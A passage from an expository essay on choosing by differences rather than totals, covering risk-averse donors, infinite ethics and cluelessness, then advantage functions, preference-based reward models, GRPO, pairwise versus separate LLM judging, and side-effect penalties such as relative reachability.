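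Cautious donors can also defeat one another's aims. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life, or a risky one, which saves four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed. For each donor, the safe project scores √1.5, or 1.22, and the risky one scores 1. Both therefore choose the safe project and achieve the equivalent of three lives saved, although they would have saved four for certain if both had chosen the risky one.

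Rio and Renzo would have done so if they had been averse to risk in what they achieve together. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only the two of them and not everyone. If it included everyone, the donors would be back to caring about the world as a whole.

Unknown odds can cause the same problem. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn, and a single ball is drawn from each urn. Bussaba saves lives if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana does if the ball from hers is red. Ten lives are at stake at the first urn and slightly more at the second. If both women choose the same urn, one of them is sure to save lives, so they would save more by both choosing the second urn than by both choosing the first. But if each dislikes unclear odds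 about her own contribution, both may choose the first.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences are not purely benevolent, but not that they are always wrong. They also accept that the argument from Rio and Renzo is not conclusive.

### In defence of cautious donors

One defence is that donors may reasonably want their lives to have meant something, and a gift that achieves nothing doesn't give them that. Greaves and colleagues find this wish understandable but doubt that it is coherent, since most of these donors hoped to find meaning by helping others. They describe a volunteer, Jon, who prefers a severe landslide to a mild one because he would save six people instead of two, although 14 would die instead of one. Jon at least can't cause the landslide, but a cautious donor acts on a similar preference.

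A more practical defence is that donors know far more about what a gift will do than about how good the world is. Risk aversion about the world's total value requires an estimate of that total. In the harvest example, the benefit from X is 35% larger than the benefit from Y after taking square roots. If the world were worth 10,000 more in both cases, the gap would fall to 11%, the same as without square roots. A donor who can't estimate the total doesn't know how cautious to be, but can still average the differences. Averaging doesn't require the total, and it avoids the problems with the coin toss and with Rio and Renzo.

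Donors may also feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose a gift has a 90% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of a side effect that leaves the world 40 worse off, for an average gain of 5. A donor who triples any net harm scores the gift at 9 − 12 = −3 and keeps the money. The same donor would score a gift that removed an existing 10% risk of that harm at only +4. This donor therefore gives new risks three times as much weight as existing ones, and may never give if every gift could do some harm. Some people would accept that asymmetry as a view about moral responsibility, but it doesn't improve the estimate of how the world will turn out.

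Comparing each gift with its rival instead of with giving nothing would avoid these problems. But combined with risk aversion, it would lead to cyclic preferences, like those of the tenant who squared each difference.

### Totals that do not exist

Averaging differences can also help when there is no total to estimate. In a game that the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described in 2004, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins or loses an amount that depends on the number of tosses. Suppose a second game uses the same coin but always pays $1 more:

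| First heads | Chance | First game | Second game | Difference × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | +$2.00 | +$3.00 | 1/2 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | −$2.00 | −$1.00 | 1/4 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | +$2.67 | +$3.67 | 1/8 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | −$4.00 | −$3.00 | 1/16 |
| … | … | … | … | … |

Multiplying the first game's payoffs by their chances gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum depends on the order of its terms. The game therefore has no well-defined expected value, and neither does the second. An agent that compared only totals could not say which game was better.

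Mark Colyvan's rule for such cases, relative expectation theory, adds up only the probability-weighted differences. Here they sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, in any order. The theory correctly ranks the second game $1 better, since it pays more however the coin lands. An agent that knows this can justifiably stop deliberating after a brief look at the rules. The theory is less helpful in deciding whether to play the first game. The difference between playing and not playing is the original series, so the answer again depends on the order of the terms.

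Colyvan's rule uses only differences within each state. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, argues that only these differences should matter even when totals are finite, because nobody can choose which state they are in. Wedgwood scores each option in each state against a benchmark, initially the average value of the options in that state, and weights the scores by how likely each state is if the person chooses that option. In the Newcomb problem, taking both boxes is always $500 above the benchmark and taking one is always $500 below, so Wedgwood recommends taking both. But the benchmark depends on which options are available. Suppose a reliable predictor puts $100 in the left box and $120 in the right if she expects someone to choose left, and $1,000 in the left and $500 in the right if she expects them to choose right. Choosing left is then $10 below the benchmark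 and choosing right is $250 below, so left is better. Adding two foolish options that each lose $10,000 would lower the benchmarks by different amounts and make right better by $80. Wedgwood would leave out options that nobody would seriously consider, but accepts that adding a sensible option can change how the others rank.

### Infinitely many people

Colyvan's rule doesn't help if the value within a single state is infinite. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, points out that this may be our actual situation, because many theories in cosmology imply that the universe will contain infinitely many people. Meacham's example is a choice about whether to steal a baby's candy in a world with infinitely many babies:

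| | Baby 1 | Baby 2 | Baby 3 | … | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the candy | 2 | 2 | 2 | … | Infinite |
| Steal from baby 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | … | Infinite |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | … | 1 |

Comparing totals gives no reason not to steal one baby's candy. Meacham's proposal, direct difference taking, compares the outcomes person by person. The infinitely many unaffected babies cancel out, leaving a difference of 1 in favour of not stealing. Stealing from every baby is also wrong, because the difference in favour of not stealing is then infinite.

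If the results are uncertain, the agent averages each person's possible results before subtracting. Suppose it could gamble all the candy, and the gamble had a one-in-three chance of raising every baby to 3 and a two-in-three chance of lowering every baby to 1. Each baby would average 1.67, so the agent should leave them at 2.

Meacham allows for sums that depend on the order of their terms by ruling out an action only if it compares worse in every order. Suppose the babies are worth 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and the agent could set all these values to 0. This is the series from the coin game, so leaving the babies alone is better in some orders and worse in others. No order takes priority, so both actions are permissible.

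The answer can also depend on what the agent counts as one item. Suppose each baby lives for three minutes. Eating all its candy at once gives a baby 2 units of happiness in the first minute and none afterwards, while rationing gives it 1 unit in each minute. Every baby is better off with rationing, which gives it 3 units instead of 2. But if the agent compares minute by minute, there are infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses, so direct difference taking permits either option. If the agent compares life by life, it has to ration. Meacham leaves that choice to the ethical theory the agent already holds.

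### Who should be compared with whom?

Person-by-person comparison also requires the agent to match people in one outcome with people in the other. Suppose odd-numbered babies start at 2 and even-numbered babies at −1, and the agent could make each of them worse off by 1:

| | Baby 1 | Baby 2 | Baby 3 | Baby 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the candy | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | … |
| Steal from every baby | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | … |
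| Difference, matching each baby with itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference, matching each baby with its neighbour | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 | … |

Stealing is clearly wrong if the agent matches each baby with itself, but if it matches each baby with a neighbour instead, the sum depends on the order of the terms and the objection to stealing disappears. The right matching is obvious here, but it may not be when an action affects who exists. Meacham requires the matching to be one-to-one and consistent across all the outcomes, and otherwise as close as possible to the ordinary facts about who is who. If several matchings fit equally well, the agent can rule out an action only if it is ruled out under all of them.

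Someone who exists in only one outcome has no counterpart in the other, so Meacham compares their welfare with zero. The zero point was arbitrary for the walker with the umbrella, but here it can affect the ranking. One person at 3 is better than two people at 1 each, but adding 10 for everyone who exists reverses the ranking, so that one person at 13 is worse than two people at 11 each.

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed comparing places instead of people. The agent starts with a finite region of space and time, compares the actions' expected value within it, and repeatedly expands the region. An action is better if, wherever the agent starts, its expected value eventually remains higher by at least some minimum amount.

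Arntzenius's method gives answers in some cases where Meacham's rule doesn't. Suppose a row of babies stretches endlessly in both directions, and the agent can give either 9 to every baby on the right or 1 to every baby in the row. Arntzenius's method favours the first action, but it would favour the second if the 9 were only 1.1. Meacham's rule permits either action in both versions. Meacham replies that the intuitions supporting Arntzenius's answers rely on thinking of the two halves of the row as equally large, which is questionable when both are infinite.

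Meacham's main objection is that Arntzenius's method can favour making everyone worse off to fit more value into the same space. Suppose infinitely many people could each have either a cubic kilometre and a life worth 1,000, or a cubic metre and a life worth 0.001. Everyone is a million times better off with more space. But a cubic kilometre holds a billion of the cramped people, whose lives are worth a million in total, so the method ranks crowding higher. This seems a much worse mistake than failing to give an answer about the row of babies. The method also has trouble when the agent is unsure how space and time are structured, because it may be impossible to identify regions of equal size to compare.

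### Effects that nobody can estimate

A donor may also be unable to rank two gifts because most of their effects are too hard to predict. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's example of a donor who can either pay for nets that protect children from malaria or grant a wish to a critically ill child. The nets seem far better. But saving lives could increase the population, which might speed up economic development or use up natural resources, and the effects on future generations could be much larger than the benefit to the children.

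Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Kollin and colleagues represent it with a range of probabilities in place of a single number, and count one gift as better than another only if no probability in the range favours the other. Suppose the possible results, adapted from their example, are:

| | Child at risk of malaria | Critically ill child | Future, if resources last | Future, if resources run out |
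|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | +50 | −100 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | +50 | −100 |

With the wish, there is a 30% chance that resources will run out, so the wish is worth 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. With the nets, the donor can say only that the chance is between 20% and 80%, so the nets are worth between −60 and 30. They are better than the wish if the chance is below 36% and worse if it is above, so the donor is clueless about which gift to choose.

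There are several reasons why a donor might leave the future out of this comparison, and they are easy to confuse:

| Reason for leaving out the future | Chance that resources run out with the nets | Chance with the wish | Expected difference for the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cancels | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| The donor judges it symmetric | 10% or 50%, equally likely | 30% | 0 |
| The donor ignores it | Anywhere from 20% to 80% | 30% | From −75 to +15 |

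A shared effect makes no difference to the choice, however much the donor learns about it. If the donor judges an effect symmetric, as Alice does in her estimate of air quality, it makes no difference on average, but new evidence could change that. In the last row, the donor has no grounds for treating the difference as zero, so leaving the effect out needs a separate justification.

### The case for bracketing

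Kollin and colleagues propose a justification, called bracketing, for setting such effects aside. The donor finds the largest groups of people for whom it is clear which gift does more good in total, and chooses on the basis of those groups. In the example, the only such group is the two children. The nets do 10 units of good for them and the wish does 1, so the donor should buy the nets.

The malaria nets give one child a definite benefit, while the effects on the future give the donor no overall reason to prefer either gift. It seems odd that the absence of a reason should outweigh a strong one. Without something like bracketing, the donor could grant the wish, or perhaps do nothing, and be no more at fault than someone who bought the nets. Bracketing doesn't treat people as less important because they live in the future, and future generations would count in full if the donor could tell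 which gift was better for everyone together. *Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025) presents bracketing as an alternative to maximising expected total value, so it isn't meant as a quicker way to reach the same answer.

A simpler version would set aside each person whose prospects are unclear and then add up the rest. Kollin and colleagues reject it because unclear effects can cancel one another. Suppose a new road costs taxpayers 1 and leads a company to build a factory in one of two villages:

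| | Taxpayers | North village | South village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory in the north | −1 | +10 | −7 | +2 |
| Factory in the south | −1 | −7 | +10 | +2 |

If the chance of a northern factory is anywhere from 20% to 80%, it isn't clear whether either village will gain on average. The simpler version ignores both villages and rejects the road because of its cost to taxpayers, although the road does more good than harm wherever the factory goes. The version that Kollin and colleagues favour counts all three groups, because the road's total effect on them is clear.

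That version can still fail to give an answer. With the original numbers, the chance that resources run out if the donor chooses the nets is between 30% and 80%. The nets can then never be better for future generations than the wish, and may be much worse, so the wish is better for them by Kollin and colleagues' own definition, although they describe the future as unclear in this case too. The two children together favour the nets, while the ill child and future generations together favour the wish. Adding whoever is left out of either group makes the comparison unclear, so bracketing gives no verdict. Raising the low end of the range from 20% to 30% therefore removes the recommendation.

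Bracketing can also rank options in a cycle. Suppose three charities have these effects:

| | People alive today | Future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 2 | 0 |
| Charity B | 1 | Anywhere from −10 to 15 |
| Charity C | 0 | 5 |

The donor prefers A to B and B to C, setting aside the future each time because the effects of B are unclear. But the effects of A and C are clear, so the donor counts everyone and prefers C to A. This cycle arises because the donor leaves out different people in different comparisons, whereas the tenant's came from weighing differences non-linearly. Kollin and colleagues offer a version for sequences of choices that keeps the donor from giving up value for nothing by going round the cycle.

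### What the donor has not thought of

Bracketing assumes that the donor can tell which effects are clear. Suppose some families use the nets for fishing, which could damage the fish stocks their village depends on. A donor who hasn't thought of this will believe that the village clearly benefits, and bracketing won't correct the mistake. The water company had the same problem when it set its limits without knowing about the river. A donor who uses bracketing therefore still has to look for side effects on the people it keeps in the comparison. Kollin and colleagues allow for an extra possibility that stands for everything the donor is unaware of. But a donor who takes it seriously may decide that even the immediate effects are unclear, and then there may be little left on which to base a choice.

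The result also depends on whether the donor compares people or places. Small changes in when people meet can change who is born later, so many future people would exist only if the donor chose a particular gift. The donor could form one group from happy people who would exist only with the nets and another from those who would exist only with the wish, and comparing the gifts over these groups would give opposite answers. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time might work better. Using regions makes a clear answer more likely, but they don't seem to matter morally in themselves, and Meacham's example of the crowded cubes shows what can go wrong when an agent treats them as if they did.

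Another worry is that a donor who sets aside unclear effects will never learn about them. Suppose the real chance that the nets exhaust resources is either 10% or 90%, and the donor thinks the odds that it is 90% are anywhere from 1 in 8 to 7 in 8. This gives the same range as before, from 20% to 80%. A study would find out which is true, at a cost of 2 to people alive today, and the donor could then choose the better gift:

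| Odds that the chance is 90% | Nets now | Wish now | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 30 | 6 | 38.1 |
| 7 in 8 | −60 | 6 | 8.9 |

Doing the study first is best across the whole range, so it is clearly better for everyone taken together, and under bracketing the donor should do it. A donor can therefore be clueless about which gift is better but not about whether to investigate.

The worry is more serious when research is expensive or unlikely to settle the question. If the study cost 12, doing it first would be worth between −1.1 and 28.1, and would no longer beat either gift across the whole range. Future generations would still gain, but the people who paid for the study would lose, so bracketing would permit it without recommending it. A donor could then keep buying nets for years without finding out whether the nets do more harm than good.

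## AI systems trained on comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) can try different actions thousands of times and see how each turns out. It receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its action in each state, to earn more reward. Much of this training relies on differences between actions or answers instead of their total value.

### The advantage of an action

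An action's advantage is how much more reward the agent can expect from taking it once than from doing what it would otherwise do:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the agent expects from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first and then follows its policy. Because V(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it from Q(s, a) doesn't change which action is best.

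*Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993) presents a method for agents that act many times a second. Suppose a program adjusts a car's steering every hundredth of a second. It can correct a bad adjustment a moment later, so the total future rewards for steering left and right might be 500.00 and 499.99. An estimate that is off by 0.1 can't show which is better. Baird's method subtracts the best action's total from each action's total and divides the result by the length of the time step. The best action then scores 0 and the other scores −0.01 / 0.01 = −1, a difference that is much easier to learn.

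In a simple simulated control problem with noise or short time steps, Baird's method learned more than 100,000 times as fast as Q-learning, a standard method that stores a total for each action. With long steps and no noise, it was only slightly faster.

Baird's method still had to learn the value of each state. Dayan and Singh (1995), in *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits*, asked whether an agent needs those values. Suppose one-way doors lead from room 1 to room 2, room 2 to room 3, and room 3 back to room 1. Room 3 also has an exit. Every move earns a reward of −1, and the agent's policy is to go to room 3 and leave.

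| Move | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 to room 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Room 2 to room 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Room 3 to room 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Total around the loop | −3 | −3 |

The policy's own action must have an advantage of zero in every state, because advantages are measured relative to that action. The advantages around any loop must also add up to the total reward. Each advantage equals the reward plus the value of the next room minus the value of the present one, so the values cancel when the agent returns to where it started. The first two moves follow the policy and have advantages of 0, so the third must have an advantage of −3 to match the loop's total reward. The agent can work out that going back to room 1 is 3 worse than leaving without calculating the value of any room.

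For smooth problems, such as steering, the second condition requires that the estimated slopes in different directions all fit one value function. Dayan and Singh tested this on two simulated control problems, and in one the policy was essentially optimal after four rounds of improvement. Their agent needed a model of how its actions would change its state and rewards.

Some problems have too few loops to determine every advantage. The method also fails if the agent discounts later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, the agent subtracts the present state's value from 0.9 times the next state's value. Adding 100 to every value then changes the difference by −10, so the constant no longer cancels.

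### Learning which answer people prefer

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. Developers can instead show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

where r is an answer's score and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). If a scores 2 and b scores 1, a should win 73% of the time. The prediction is the same if they score 102 and 101, so people's choices can't show which pair of scores is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this undetermined constant can differ from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 5 on one question may therefore be worse than an answer that scores 1 on another.

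This matters when a system generates several answers and gives the user the one with the highest score. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, warn that this may be the least bad of several unacceptable answers. They let people reject all the answers, and fix the score for rejection at 0. For example:

| Scores | First answer wins if people must choose | First answer chosen | Second answer chosen | Both rejected |
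|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73% | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −1 and −2 | 73% | 24% | 9% | 67% |

The two pairs look identical if people must choose one option from each. Letting people reject both options allows them to show that the second pair is bad, much as including "do nothing" as an option could reveal the lead in the water company's pipe.

Rho and Lee's system generates answers in small batches and stops when one is good enough. With a strict threshold, it wrongly accepted 70% fewer answers than a system that always returned its highest-scoring answer. A looser threshold made it about 22% faster on average. But people can reject an answer only for flaws they notice.

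### Comparing answers within a group

Developers also train language models by having them answer the same question several times. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the others. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the formula, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, as

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

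Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Taking 10 from every reward makes no difference:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Reward minus 10 | −3 | −5 | −4 | −4 |
| Advantage in both cases | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the 10 is a penalty for recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine, and all three answers recommend it. The rewards reflect the danger correctly, but training still makes answer 1 more likely, including its dangerous dose.

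If every answer to a question gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question, "however many of those rollouts [attempts] were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). Developers may not notice, because the usual measures of training progress still look normal (*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026). *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. This doesn't prove that the lack of a learning signal on those problems held the model back, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

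*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies, including generating new answers, skipping such questions, and adding another signal, such as how uncertain the model was about each word. Skipping a question saves computing time but doesn't teach the model what was wrong with its answers.

A different answer can reveal the flaw. Suppose the model also produces a clumsy answer that recommends a safe dose and earns a reward of 4:

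| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −3 | −5 | −4 | 4 |
| Advantage | −0.28 | −0.85 | −0.57 | +1.70 |

Training now makes all three dangerous answers less likely. But the model has to produce a safe answer first. If only 1% of its answers are safe, the chance of including one is about 8% in a group of 8 answers and 47% in a group of 64. If the model never produces one, a larger group won't help, though the developers could supply a safe answer themselves.

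When only one answer in a group has a flaw, GRPO's penalty may not reflect how serious the flaw is. *ViRA* (2026), a study of AI agents that zoom in on parts of large images, considers a group of 12 correct answers, one of which loses a little reward for an unnecessary zoom. However small the deduction, that answer's advantage is −√11, or about −3.32. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1, so training discourages the unnecessary zoom more strongly than the mistake.

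By the same formula, if one answer in a group of 12 does enormous harm and the answers are otherwise equal, that answer also gets −3.32. The penalty doesn't grow with the harm because the formula divides by the group's own standard deviation, not because it takes differences. *ViRA* proposes dividing the advantages of a whole batch of questions by the same number, which keeps penalties in proportion within the batch.

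### Preferences that form a cycle

Christiano, who told the story of Alice and Bob, also favours comparisons for training AI systems. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay on Arbital, he says rating a single action feels very hard, because the right rating depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. A rater using the whole scale would have to notice slight differences between actions and rate them consistently. Choosing the better of two actions is easier and avoids some of the noise in separate ratings. It is especially useful early in training, when every answer is bad but some are less bad than others.

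Christiano represents a comparison as C(a, a′), which is positive if a is better than a′ and negative if it is worse. Swapping the two reverses the sign. A developer can train a model by repeatedly sampling two answers and making the better one more likely. If C is just the difference between two scores, this favours the answer with the highest score. But suppose a judge's comparisons of three answers form a cycle:

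| | Against brief | Against detailed | Against friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| Detailed | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Friendly | +3 | −2 | 0 |

No answer is best, because each loses to one of the others. Christiano treats the table as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player secretly picks an answer, and C is the amount the first wins from the second. The equilibrium is a mix of answers that no opponent can beat on average. Here it is to give the brief answer a third of the time, the detailed one half the time and the friendly one a sixth of the time. Against an opponent who always plays the friendly answer, for example, the mix averages

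1/3 × (−3) + 1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 0 = 0

It also averages 0 against the other two. Christiano says training will lead to this equilibrium if it settles, but it may not settle. A model that always switched to whichever answer beat its last one would go round the cycle forever.

If the judge says only which answer wins, not by how much, the equilibrium chooses each answer a third of the time. Christiano thinks this would be fine for most purposes, because no alternative reliably outperforms any answer in the mix. For instance, the friendly answer beats the brief one but loses to the detailed one, which the brief one beats. But recording only wins can hide a rare disaster. For example, if the judge compared actual results, the water company's chemical would beat the machine 98% of the time. The equilibrium also doesn't reveal a flaw that all three answers share.

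A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a single set of scores fits the comparisons exactly only if the log-odds of winning add up to zero around every loop, a test much like Dayan and Singh's. If the numbers in the table are log-odds, they add up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Developers can still fit the model, but the resulting scores may reverse the ranking people would give after careful thought. Comparisons that pass the test can still be biased, for example if a judge consistently favours concise answers.

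### Judging answers in pairs or one at a time

Developers often use language models instead of people as judges. They can show the judge two answers and ask which is better, or have it score each separately. Experiments have given mixed results on which method works better.

In an early study, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both methods on ordinary answers and on pairs in which one answer looked good but didn't follow the instructions. They also tried a hybrid method, in which the judge first comments on each answer separately and then compares them. For the judge GPT-4o mini, the share of verdicts that matched people's judgements was:

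| | Scored separately | Compared in pairs | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 62% | 67% | 64% |
| Misleading answers | 78% | 68% | 78% |

The researchers had judges explain their pairwise verdicts, then read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but chosen that answer anyway. In those cases the judge gave the flaw too little weight, so a longer search for flaws might not have helped.

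In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues made the less-preferred answer in each pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its factual content. Across four judges, this reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those based on separate scores. In another test, they took answers that broke one or two formatting instructions and made them sound more confident. This made pairwise judges much more likely to choose them over answers that followed every instruction, but hardly affected separate scoring.

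Part of the reason may be that pairwise judges rarely call a tie. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, but pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases. They may have relied on tone to choose between these answers. Pairwise verdicts also formed cycles in about 6% to 11% of the cases checked.

A judge may even give different verdicts on the same two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to compare closely matched answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers, which may explain some of these changes. When the same judges scored the answers separately, the two scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for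 the other, so a clear winner in a pairwise test may be only slightly better.

More recent experiments have found large benefits from pairwise judging. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers. When GPT-5 scored the answers separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it compared them directly. Choosing by separate scores achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones, and choosing by direct comparison achieved 61.2%. Those figures include 500 pairs with an obviously bad answer, which made both methods look better. When the scores tied but one answer was better, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time.

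Landesberg also found that 74% of the variation in GPT-5's separate scores was between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. A judge can therefore look accurate overall by recognising which questions tend to get good answers, but this doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

Separate scoring can also miss subtle errors. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether five judges could recognise when an answer used a user's history appropriately. When answers were scored separately, the better one scored higher in 63.0% of 403 pairs and tied in another 35.9%. In direct comparisons, judges chose correctly 89.0% of the time, but they might not have spotted the same error without a better answer beside it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes a similar result for human graders. Their pairwise judgements ranked answers almost perfectly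 by quality, while their scores barely did so.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how reliably judges distinguish between AI systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions from MT-Bench, a common test of chatbots, the reliability of a single judge's scores was limited to about 0.60 to 0.80, depending on the panel of judges, no matter how many questions it scored. Having the judge compare answers in pairs raised this limit to 0.986, although that estimate is based on only 11 systems. The gap was smaller for some other sets of questions, where the limit for separate scores reached 0.93 with current judges. High reliability can also reflect a bias that the judges share, such as a preference for confident answers even when those answers are wrong.

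The order of the answers matters too. Anand found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which exceeds the 7.0-point improvement researchers typically report in such comparisons. Testing both orders reduces this bias. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judges of mathematical proofs, counts a pairwise verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders. One model was right 36.4% of the time when scoring proofs separately but only 0.8% of the time when comparing them in pairs. Another was right 18.9% of the time when scoring separately and 32.0% in pairs.

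These results suggest that pairwise judging is better at detecting small differences but more easily misled by a confident tone or other superficial features. Jeong and colleagues' hybrid method reduces the second problem, and commenting on each answer separately also gives the judge a chance to notice a flaw that both answers share. But the model won't learn about that flaw if the developer trains it only on the final verdict. The developer would have to train it on the comments as well, or let the judge reject both answers.

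## Relative reachability and other penalties for side effects

An agent with a side-effect penalty compares each action with a baseline, much as a judge that can reject both answers also compares each one with a fixed standard. The water company and the donors used differences to find out which option was better, but this agent loses reward for the difference itself, since any change that the task doesn't require might do harm.

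It is easy to reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but much harder to list everything it should leave alone on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty from the task reward:

total reward = task reward − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a robot loses 2 points of reward to the delay if it walks round a vase, and gets a penalty of 10 if it breaks the vase. It will walk round. If its task is to make an omelette worth 50 points, and breaking the eggs brings the same penalty of 10, it will still break the eggs. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however valuable it was.

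### Counting the futures that are lost

Krakovna and colleagues base their measure on reachability, which is how easily an agent in one state could get to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, the maximum is over all the policies it could follow, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is just the chance of ever getting there.

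Some earlier methods penalised an agent for making one particular state, usually the starting state, harder to reach. That penalty hits its maximum after a single irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all n states x. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

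Suppose a world contains two vases and nothing else that matters, so it has four possible states. The agent can break a vase but can't mend one. With γ = 1 and both vases intact in the baseline, the penalties before multiplying by β are:

| Current state | States the agent can still reach | States lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | All four | 0 | 0 |
| Only vase 1 broken | This one, both broken | 2 | 1/2 |
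| Only vase 2 broken | This one, both broken | 2 | 1/2 |
| Both broken | This one | 3 | 3/4 |

If vase 2 would have broken anyway, and the agent saved it but broke vase 1, the penalty would be 1/4. The saved vase doesn't make up for the broken one, because gains don't count.

The penalty grows more slowly than the damage. In a world with many vases, breaking k of them brings a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first vase adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the tenth about 0.001, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, but someone would then have to choose the weights.

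### Two routes that break the same vase

Suppose the robot in this world earns 50 for delivering its box and loses 1 for each step. Two short routes go straight through vase 1, and a longer one goes round it. If β is 20, breaking the vase costs 20 × 1/2 = 10:

| Route | Steps | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, through the vase | 5 | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| B, through the vase | 6 | 44 | 10 | 34 |
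| C, round the vase | 9 | 41 | 0 | 41 |

Routes A and B both break the vase, so that harm cancels when the robot compares them, and A is better by 1 with or without the penalty. But the penalty compares each route with inaction, which counts the broken vase against both A and B, so the robot takes route C. The penalty therefore includes a harm that a direct comparison of A and B leaves out, just as comparing the water company's machine with leaving the pipe alone could reveal the lead.

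If C didn't exist, the robot would take A, unless the penalty was above 45. It would then stand still, which scores 0.

A harm that would happen anyway still cancels, as the lead did when it would have reached the water regardless. If the vase is about to fall off its shelf, the robot is not penalized for walking through it. The penalty is meant to cover only changes that the agent causes, so it also gives the robot no reason to catch the vase.

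### What counts as doing nothing?

The baseline could be the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It could also be inaction, the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never done anything. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced another choice, stepwise inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

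Krakovna and colleagues compare these baselines using a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent lifts it off, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for doing so. Suppose the agent has 20 steps, and the vase breaks at step 5 if nobody touches it. If the agent lifts it off and then puts it back on the belt, it breaks at step 8.

A simple penalty is 1 for each step at which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. For stepwise inaction, the penalty is 1 for each action that changes whether the vase is going to break. The last two columns show what happens if nobody has asked the agent to save the vase, perhaps because its owner is throwing it away:

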